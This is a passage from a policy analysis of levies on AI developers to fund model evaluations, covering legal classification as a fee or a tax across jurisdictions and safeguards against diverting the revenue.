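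There is a reasonable case for charging the open-model developer more than $66,700, because its models may be as dangerous as anyone else's and it cannot recall them once people have downloaded copies. But other companies earn money by running those models for customers, and researchers use them freely, so a large charge would make one firm pay for something that benefits many. Charging the companies that run open models commercially would spread the cost better. The law would then have to cover more than frontier developers, since these companies would owe the levy on their AI revenue even if they had trained no models themselves.

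### Would developers move abroad?

Moving lets a developer escape a levy only if the levy depends on where its offices or computers are. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. He wants the money for European culture, but the same base would suit an evaluation fund.

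If the levy were based on sales in the country, a developer could avoid it only by leaving the market. At a rate of 0.067%, a developer with $10 billion in annual sales there would save $6.7 million a year by leaving, but it would lose $100 million in profit even if its profit margin were only 1%. Strict testing could give it a stronger reason to leave, though the levy would add little to that.

Basing the levy on domestic data centres would be riskier, because developers can often choose where to build, and a country that wants the investment might cut the rate to attract it. Counting a developer's computing worldwide would solve this, but officials would then have to check records from other countries.

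Levies in several countries could together become expensive. If ten countries each raised $100 million by charging the four developers a levy on their worldwide revenue, developer A would owe $467 million a year, or 0.67% of its revenue. Much of that money might go to repeating the same tests. Governments could keep the total down by sharing evaluations and dividing one budget according to where developers make their sales.

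## Whether the charge is a fee or a tax in law

A government needs legal power to collect a levy, and that power often depends on whether the charge counts as a fee or a tax. Roughly, a fee pays for something the government does for the payer or because of the payer, while a tax raises money for the public's benefit whether or not the payer gets anything back.

An agency can often set a fee itself, but only a legislature can authorise a tax. A tax may also need broader approval, such as two-thirds of the legislature in California or every member state in the European Union. Unlike a tax, a fee normally cannot exceed the cost of the work it pays for. An evaluation levy is awkward to classify because testing a model helps its developer find faults and also protects people who never use it.

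### The American tests

The strictest American test comes from *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States*, a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had charged cable companies 30 cents per subscriber to recover its estimated annual cost of regulating cable television, about $1.145 million. The FCC relied on a 1952 law that lets federal agencies charge for their services based on factors including "value to the recipient".

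By five votes to two, the justices sent the charge back to the FCC. They held that a fee is charged for a voluntary act, such as applying for permission to practise medicine or run a broadcasting station, and pays for a benefit that other people don't share. Some of the FCC's work protected the public, so the companies did not have to pay for all of the agency's work. A congressional committee had wanted the industry to cover the FCC's full costs, but Congress had not written that into the 1952 law.

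In a companion case about yearly charges on gas and power companies, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency can charge a fee under the 1952 law only to those who apply for its services or receive a specific benefit. A federal agency therefore could not use that law to impose a general evaluation levy on AI developers, because most of them would not have requested an evaluation.

Congress can authorise such a levy if it does so explicitly. In *Skinner, Secretary of Transportation v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a company challenged a bill for $53,023.52, its share of the cost of federal pipeline safety programmes. Congress had ordered the Secretary of Transportation to recover the whole cost from pipeline operators. The company argued that the charge was a tax, and that Congress needed to give much stricter instructions when it delegated its power to tax.

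The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that Congress may make regulated firms pay for work that benefits the public, as long as it makes that intention clear and gives the agency adequate guidance. The pipeline law easily met this standard:

- only firms covered by the two pipeline safety laws had to pay;
- the money could pay only for administering those laws;
- the Secretary could base the charge only on pipeline length, the volume carried over distance, revenue or a combination of them;
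- total fees could not exceed 105% of what Congress had appropriated for the work that year.

The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* reported that the Justice Department had feared the case would threaten user fees in general, although it involved only about $9 million. The headline is misleading. The justices did not decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax, because the same rule on delegation applied to both.

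Whether a charge is a fee or a tax still affects how it must be enacted and where it can be challenged. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives, and federal courts generally may not block a state tax if the taxpayer has an adequate remedy in the state's own courts. The First Circuit's *San Juan Cellular Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission of Puerto Rico* (1992) involved a similar rule for Puerto Rico. The commission had charged a private telephone company 3% of its gross revenue, and the company could sue in federal court only if the charge was not a tax.

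The judges described a spectrum from taxes to fees. At the tax end, a legislature charges many or all citizens, puts the money in a general fund and spends it for the whole community. At the fee end, an agency charges the firms it regulates and puts the money in a special fund to cover its regulatory costs. For charges in between, courts look mainly at how the government uses the money. The 3% charge was close to the fee end because an agency imposed it, kept the proceeds separate and spent them on regulation. An earlier court had found that a Connecticut truck registration fee was a tax because it raised $10 million to cover costs of $90,000.

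An evaluation levy would look much more like a fee under *San Juan Cellular* than under *National Cable* (1974). The First Circuit explained the difference by noting that *National Cable* interpreted one particular statute. The same charge can therefore be a tax for one legal purpose and a fee for another, so a developer and a government may both have reasonable arguments about the label.

### Funding without a yearly vote

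A levy that goes straight into a fund also bypasses the yearly votes in which Congress decides how much most agencies can spend. The Supreme Court upheld another arrangement that bypasses those votes in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The bureau, which regulates consumer lending, takes its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a limit set in law. The Court rejected the argument by trade groups for payday lenders that this broke the constitutional rule that the government may spend only what Congress has appropriated.

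The justices rejected that argument by seven votes to two. They held that an appropriation need only be a law that authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes. A permanent evaluation levy could meet that test if Congress named the source of the money and what it could pay for.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is a closer precedent because it concerned a levy on an industry. Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises communications for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, as in the cost-recovery formula for an AI levy. The rate was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022, hundreds of times the 0.067% in the AI example.

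The law sets no numerical limit on this charge. It requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the subsidy programmes, and the challengers argued that the FCC could therefore raise as much as it liked. The justices held, by six votes to three, that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC cannot collect more than the programmes need.

That reasoning works only if the law also limits what the money is for. Congress had specified who should benefit from universal service and required the subsidised services to be essential, affordable and already in wide use. An AI law would similarly need to specify which developers it covers, which dangers evaluators should look for, and whether the fund may pay for research into methods. It could still leave the tests to the commissioning body. The majority in *Consumers' Research* accepted that universal service could change with technology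 as long as the FCC followed the criteria Congress had set.

The majority did not rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services, because the challengers made no specific arguments about them. An AI law should therefore not let officials spend its fund on whatever other safety work they consider useful.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent argued that Congress itself must set the rate of a tax, or at least cap what it raises. He was less strict about fees, because the cost of the work limits how much the government can charge. In his view, a fee can pay for a cost the payer imposes as well as a benefit it receives. The majority called the distinction between fees and taxes a "morass" and pointed out that a numerical cap could be meaningless, because Congress could let an agency raise up to $5 trillion.

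A cautious legislature could satisfy both sides by defining the fund's work carefully and adding a realistic cap, such as $150 million a year for a fund expected to cost $100 million. The extra protection would be worthwhile because lower courts disagreed about the universal service charge. The Fifth Circuit struck it down nine to seven after panels in three circuits had upheld it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fifth Circuit found the charge had none of the characteristics of a fee.

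### How much a private body can decide

The Universal Service Fund also has a private administrator, a non-profit company owned by an association of telephone carriers. It collects the contributions, distributes the subsidies and estimates the next quarter's costs. The challengers argued that the FCC had given the company the government's power to set the charge.

Two older Supreme Court cases about coal let a private body recommend industry rules but require a public agency to decide on them. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

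The justices found in *Consumers' Research* that the FCC firmly controlled the administrator. The FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and sets the rules for spending the money. Anyone who objects to a decision by the administrator can ask the FCC to review it afresh. The FCC rarely changes the administrator's estimates, but the majority held that this did not matter because the estimates cannot take effect without the FCC's approval.

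A non-profit could probably run an AI evaluation fund on the same terms. It could estimate the budget, send out bills and pay evaluators, while a federal agency approved the charge and the spending rules. This would weaken the non-profit's main advantage, its distance from politicians, because an agency with enough control to satisfy the courts could also cut the budget or replace the board. A private body that only spends public money under contract may need less supervision than one that sets a compulsory charge, but either would be legally safer if developers could appeal to the agency.

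An industry standards body like the one Demis Hassabis has proposed would be more exposed to legal challenge, because developers would help to run it and it would decide whether their competitors could release a model. It might face a case like the one against FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms, which tried to expel Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that expulsion without that review gave a private body too much power. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

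The ruling was preliminary and concerned FINRA's power to expel members, not its fees. But it suggests that a private AI body should not be able to block a model until a federal agency has had time to review the decision. The fees may also be open to legal challenge, because FINRA's fees can take effect before the SEC approves them, whereas the FCC makes the final decision on the universal service charge before companies pay it. A new AI body would be safer if it copied the FCC's procedure.

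Making the commissioning body a public agency avoids the limits on private power, but not every constitutional problem. Courts might strike down the rule suggested earlier, that the government could dismiss board members only for misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a double version of this protection at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, where the SEC could remove board members, and the president could remove SEC commissioners, only for good cause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately that delegating power to independent agencies raises "substantial" constitutional questions. A budget formula written into law is therefore probably a safer protection than limits on dismissing board members.

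### California's two-thirds rule

California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house of the legislature to approve a state tax increase. That means 54 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 27 of the 40 senators, compared with 41 and 21 for an ordinary law.

In 1997 California's supreme court allowed the legislature to charge paint makers and other companies for treating and preventing lead poisoning in children. The court treated the charge as a regulatory fee because it made companies pay for harm connected with their products, so a simple majority was enough to pass it. Voters responded in 2010 by approving Proposition 26, which made the rule for taxes much broader by defining almost any compulsory state charge as a tax unless it fits a listed exception.

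The most relevant exception covers the state's reasonable regulatory costs for issuing licences and carrying out investigations, inspections and audits. Others cover a specific benefit or service that the state provides only to those who pay. The state must prove that an exception applies and that it charges no more than its reasonable costs. It must also show that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden the payer creates or the benefit it receives.

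A charge for auditing AI developers could fit the exception for regulatory costs, but a broader levy would be less likely to. If $30 million of a $100 million fund paid for testing models made by foreign developers that did not contribute, the companies paying the levy could argue that they had neither caused that cost nor received a special benefit from the work.

Dividing the bill by revenue could also invite a legal challenge in California. In the earlier example of four developers, A pays about 23 times as much as D and could object if evaluators spent the same time on each company's models. The state could reply that A's models reach more people and therefore deserve more testing, but it would need evidence. It could reduce the risk by basing each developer's charge partly on the number of its models tested and partly on its revenue.

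### Parliamentary control in Britain

Since the Bill of Rights of 1689, the British government has needed Parliament's consent to raise money. Courts apply the rule even when the payer has agreed to the charge. After the First World War, the minister in charge of food supplies gave a dairy company a licence to buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The company agreed but then refused to pay. In 1922 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the minister had no power to impose the charge.

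An AI regulator would need an Act that clearly authorised its levy, whether ministers called it a fee or a tax. Parliament could leave the rates to regulations, as it did for the gambling levy. British courts can strike down regulations that go beyond the powers in an Act, but not the Act itself for delegating too much. A bill that imposes a charge on the public usually also needs a resolution of the House of Commons, which only a minister can propose. A backbencher would therefore struggle to create a levy that the government opposed.

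Under the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, a fee should normally recover the full cost of a service and no more. A department that wants to charge more, or to charge firms for work that benefits other people, needs clear legal authority and the Treasury's agreement.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) separately decides how to classify the charge in the national accounts. It generally treats a compulsory payment as a tax if the payer gets nothing of comparable value in return. A licence charge can count as payment for a service if officials do real checks and the charge is in proportion to the cost of those checks. The ONS has classified the television licence fee as a tax since 2006, even though the money mainly funds the BBC.

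Under these tests, the ONS would probably treat a bill for examining one developer's model as a fee and a general evaluation levy as a tax. Classifying the levy as a tax can add it and the spending it supports to the government's totals for taxes and public spending, which gives the Treasury another reason to resist it. The classification does not determine whether a charge is legal.

### Unanimity in the European Union

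The European Union can pass most rules for its single market under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, with the agreement of the European Parliament and at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But Article 114 excludes "fiscal provisions". Harmonising taxes generally requires every member state to agree, so one government can block a proposal.

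In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on some of the revenue of large digital companies. The proposal failed the following year because a few governments refused to support it. The Digital Services Act, which includes a supervisory fee on large platforms, became law in 2022 under Article 114. The Act's main purpose is to regulate online services, and the fee only recovers the cost of supervision. The General Court later ruled on the fee but did not remove the duty to pay it.

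The EU's AI Act also rests mainly on Article 114, so legislators could probably add a similar fee for testing frontier models. The fee should go to the authority that enforces the Act and cover its enforcement costs. If it also funded general research or the EU's ordinary budget, a company or government could argue more plausibly that it was a tax and needed unanimity.

### Three possible charges

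A charge for testing the payer's own model is the safest of the three main designs in all four legal systems, because the payer causes the cost and the government can show what it spent. A general evaluation levy is also workable almost everywhere if it is drafted carefully. A tax on training compute that is also meant to slow AI development faces the most obstacles.

| Jurisdiction | Charge for testing the payer's own model | General evaluation levy | Compute tax to slow development |
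|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Safest, especially if the developer is applying for permission to release a model | Fairly safe if Congress clearly orders full cost recovery and limits its use | Congress should set the rate itself, in a bill that starts in the House |
| California | Safest; probably needs only a simple majority | Doubtful for work beyond regulating the payers | Needs two-thirds of each house |
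| Britain | Safest; probably a fee if set at cost | Lawful under a clear Act, but probably a tax in the national accounts | Lawful if Parliament approves it as a tax |
| European Union | Safest; can probably pass by qualified majority | Probably the same if it funds only supervision | Probably needs unanimity |

A yearly charge on developers that covers all tests of their models would keep much of this legal safety without the drawbacks of billing for each test. The law could fix each developer's share in advance and require the regulator to publish its costs. Taxes or donations could fund research into new methods where the courts might object to charging developers for it.

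The compute tax would be hard to classify as a fee because it is meant to discourage an activity. The justices wrote in *National Cable* that charges heavy enough to do so are "in the nature of 'taxes'". The First Circuit accepted in *San Juan Cellular* that a regulatory fee may deliberately make some conduct more expensive, but a charge far above the cost of regulation would still resemble Connecticut's $10 million truck fee. Sammet and Wale's example bill for ChatGPT alone would be ten times the evaluation fund's $100 million budget.

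In *EPA's Existing Authority to Impose a Carbon "Tax"*, Elliott, a law professor and former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues that the agency could already charge for carbon emissions under the 1952 law. He sees the charge as a user fee for disposing of waste in the public's air. The argument transfers poorly to a compute charge, because AI developers train models on computers that they own or rent privately. It would fit better if they used a government supercomputer.

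In the European Union, tradable permits might be easier to pass than a compute tax. A proposed EU carbon tax failed in the 1990s because it needed unanimity, but governments later created a market in emission permits by majority vote. A similar system could limit the total computing used for training and let developers trade permits. But emissions trading is based on the EU's environmental powers, so it does not prove that Article 114 would support a market in computing.

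In the US Senate, a tax is sometimes easier to pass than a regulatory charge. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a budget bill can pass by simple majority. A compute tax might qualify for a budget bill, while a requirement that developers admit evaluators probably would not, since its main effect is not on the budget. Congress could therefore tax developers without giving anyone the power to test their models.

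A legislature that wants both to fund evaluation and to slow AI development should pass two separate laws, an evaluation levy and a compute tax. A court that struck down the tax would then leave the levy in place, and developers could not use the tax's purpose as evidence that the levy was a tax too.

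## Keeping the money for its purpose

Developers may accept a levy because it pays for testing, and courts may treat it as a fee for the same reason. Both justifications weaken if the government spends the money on something else. It can openly transfer levy income to other programmes, or block the agency from spending it. It can also spend every dollar as promised but cut its own contribution to the same work, which is called substitution.

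Substitution is the hardest to spot because the levy's accounts show nothing wrong. Suppose a government spends $60 million of tax money a year on testing AI models, and a new levy on developers raises another $100 million. If the government then cuts its own contribution to $10 million, the total is $110 million, not the $160 million the public might expect. An auditor would find that the whole levy was spent on testing, even though total spending on testing rose by only $50 million. The other half of the levy has in effect paid for whatever the government did with the money it saved. Officials can also say they would have made the cut anyway, and nobody can prove otherwise from the accounts.

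### Emergency-call fees in American states

Most American states add a charge to phone bills to pay for the 911 emergency call service. The charge averages about $1 a month for a mobile line. The Federal Communications Commission has reported to Congress every year since 2009 on states that use the money for other things.

The FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024) found that in 2023, $215.7 million of the $4.03 billion collected, or 5.35%, went to other uses. From 2015 to 2023, the yearly amount put to other uses was lowest in 2016, at $128.9 million (FCC, *Ninth Annual Report to Congress*, 2017), and highest in 2017, at almost $285 million according to the FCC. The total for the nine years was about $1.86 billion.

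New Jersey puts its phone fee into a trust fund named after the 911 system, but state law lets the fund pay for many other things. Of the $131.2 million collected in 2023, the FCC could connect only $24.7 million with 911. The other 81% helped to pay for programmes such as rural policing, National Guard support and the state police, whose remaining operating budget was $338 million. New Jersey would have a police force without the fee, so this open transfer is probably also a substitution, with the fee replacing other taxes.

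Rhode Island did better with a stricter fund. The FCC's *Twelfth Annual Report to Congress* (2020) lists it among the five states that diverted fees in 2019. Since October of that year, all of its fee income has gone into a restricted account that pays only for the state's 911 agency, and the FCC's *Thirteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2021) no longer lists the state. The two states' experience suggests that a fund's permitted uses protect the money more than its name does.

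Publicity had little effect at first. The FCC's first report identified eight jurisdictions that diverted 911 fees, and its eighth identified nine, according to *Eight States, Puerto Rico Divert 911 Fees for Other Purposes* by NPSTC, a group that represents public safety organisations. By 2021 the FCC listed only three states, but the amount diverted had barely fallen because New York and New Jersey were still among them.

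Financial penalties may have done more to shorten the list. West Virginia received none of the $109.25 million in federal 911 grants available in 2019 because it had diverted fees, according to NGA's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells 911 technology. West Virginia was off the list by 2021, although the FCC also changed its definition of proper spending that year. The same penalty gives New York little reason to stop, because the state moved $109.2 million of fee income to its general budget in 2023, about as much as the national grant programme had offered to all states.

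### Money that agencies could not spend

Applicants' fees have funded the US Patent and Trademark Office since the early 1990s, but Congress decides each year how much the office may spend. Before 2011, fees above that limit stayed in the Treasury, where they helped offset other spending. Common estimates put the total withheld over two decades at close to $1 billion. In 2011 alone, the amount withheld was about $209 million, while more than 650,000 patent applications were waiting for a first examination.

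The America Invents Act of 2011 created a reserve fund for fees collected above the yearly limit. Only the patent office can use this money, though Congress must still release it. The fund made it harder to spend the fees elsewhere but did not protect them from the automatic budget cuts that began in 2013. Those cuts blocked roughly $148 million of patent fees in their first year, even though applicants had paid them for the office's services.

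The same cuts apply to the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, even though its levy doesn't pass through the Treasury. At the recent rate of 5.7%, the cut to its $399.7 million budget for 2025 is about $22.8 million. The PCAOB can generally use the withheld money the following year, when a similar amount is withheld, so after the first year the cuts delay spending more than they reduce it. A new evaluation fund would face that first cut just as it was hiring, so Congress should explicitly exempt the fund.

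### Britain's apprenticeship levy

Since 2017, large British employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million towards apprenticeships. The levy raised about £3.9 billion in 2023–24. The government budgeted about £2.6 billion for apprenticeships in England and gave the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments roughly £500 million, which left about £800 million for the Treasury.

This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the Treasury sets the English training budget in advance and the law does not tie it to what the levy raises. When wages rise, levy income rises too, but the training budget does not have to.

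The levy also replaced much of the tax money that had paid for apprenticeships. England spent roughly £1.5 billion on them in 2015–16, and its budget had grown by only about £1.1 billion by 2023–24, far less than employers were paying. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, and inflation accounts for part of it. A fixed-rate AI levy would carry the same risk, because its income would rise with the industry whether or not the testing budget did.

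### New York's use of levy revenue

New York's DFS, the financial regulator that will oversee frontier developers, already collects levies that partly pay for other state programmes. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* (2025), Adrienne Harris, who then ran the department, listed firefighter training, newborn health screening, free childhood vaccinations, and investigations of insurance fraud and building-code violations. She called these "insurance-related initiatives", though newborn screening is much less clearly related to insurance than fraud investigations are.

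Harris did not say in her testimony how much levy money goes to these programmes. She gave a total of $514 million for the 2024 financial year, but that also includes penalties and compensation that firms paid to consumers. DFS receives no money from the state's general budget, and Harris recalled that it was underfunded and understaffed when she arrived in 2021, with backlogs lasting years. She did not blame the transfers, but a regulator can evidently run short of staff even when the firms it regulates pay all its costs.

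The RAISE Act does not reliably prevent such transfers. It limits charges to administrative costs, which should stop DFS from billing developers directly for firefighter training. But the state's existing levies have similar wording about operating expenses, and the legislature has still moved some of the proceeds. A limit on what DFS may charge for does not bind legislators when they write a later budget. They could describe school computing lessons as AI-related, just as they describe vaccinations as insurance-related.

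Money could also end up paying for other work without any transfer. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described the new office that will administer the Act as a central body for digital safety and technological governance, which is a much wider job than overseeing frontier developers. If developers paid the whole $10.4 million budgeted for the Act while a quarter of the staff and systems served other work, they would be subsidising that work by $2.6 million a year.

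DFS could reduce this risk itself because the Act gives it broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It could publish the costs it charges to developers, subtract any surplus from the next year's bills, and require staff to record their hours. Legislators could still take the money, but they would have to do it publicly.

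### Which protections have worked

| Protection | Where governments have used it | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal fund | 911 fees in New Jersey and Rhode Island | Poorly in New Jersey, where the fund has many permitted uses; well in Rhode Island, where it has one |
| Collection outside the treasury | PCAOB | Kept the money for audit oversight, but automatic cuts still apply |
| Cap tied to cost | PCAOB and New York's DFS | Well at the PCAOB; less well in New York, where the state adds other programmes |
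| Return of surpluses | The EU's fee on large platforms | The Commission is crediting its 2025 surplus to payers, but only in 2027 |
| Published accounts | The FCC's reports on 911 fees | Exposed diversion without ending it |
| Floor on public funding | American drug-approval fees | Protected drug reviews, partly at the expense of other work |

Published accounts are much more useful when someone outside the government spending the money checks them. New Jersey and New York both told the FCC that they had diverted nothing in 2023, but the FCC examined their laws and spending figures and concluded otherwise. An evaluation fund should therefore have an outside auditor with access to its records. The auditor should also report how much tax money the government spends on the same work.

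A floor on public funding is the only protection in the table aimed directly at substitution, but it can shift cuts to other work instead of preventing them. The FDA had to meet such a floor to collect drug companies' fees, and in the 1990s it did so partly by shrinking its other programmes. An AI agency might protect its testing budget by cutting the staff who act on the results.

A matching rule might work better. The law that creates the levy could require the government to add $1 for every $5 that developers pay, so a $100 million levy would bring in $20 million of tax money. Ministers would then have to change the law to reduce their share, so they could not do it quietly. The rule would not stop them from cutting AI work outside the fund.

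Some levies legitimately serve several purposes, such as testing models and researching new methods. The FCC's rules for phone charges that fund both 911 and other purposes are a useful example. A state complies if it dedicates a fixed sum or percentage to 911 and keeps that money separate. New Jersey failed because it put all the money into one account and didn't set a fixed share for 911.

### The case against earmarking

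Reserving money for one purpose can protect waste as well as useful work. Most public programmes compete for tax money, so legislators regularly ask whether another hospital or school would do more good than the programme does. A programme with its own income escapes much of that competition. The PCAOB's salaries before the recent cuts would probably have attracted more attention in an ordinary budget.

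An earmarked levy can also raise the wrong amount. Massachusetts collected $167.1 million in 911 fees in 2023, which was 340% of the state's estimate of what the service cost. That estimate leaves out grants, training and administration, so the actual surplus was much smaller. Nationally, fees covered only 51% of the estimated cost of 911 services. Some places may therefore have more money than they need while others have too little, and no state can spend its surplus on another state's call centres.

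Payers and recipients also adapt to restrictions on how the money can be spent. Critics of Britain's apprenticeship levy say employers relabelled management courses for existing staff as apprenticeships because they could not spend the levy on other training. Evaluators could do the same with an AI evaluation fund by presenting research they already wanted to do as a test of dangerous abilities.

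These are strong arguments against guaranteeing a fund a fixed share of a fast-growing industry's spending. They are weaker against a levy that covers an approved budget and returns any surplus, because a smaller budget then means a smaller levy. But officials with a dependable income can usually think of more work to do. Every few years, outside reviewers could assess whether the fund's tests had found anything useful and whether a cheaper programme would have found it too. If the results were disappointing, the legislature could cut the levy and return the money to the developers, which would not give the treasury a reason to underfund the testing.
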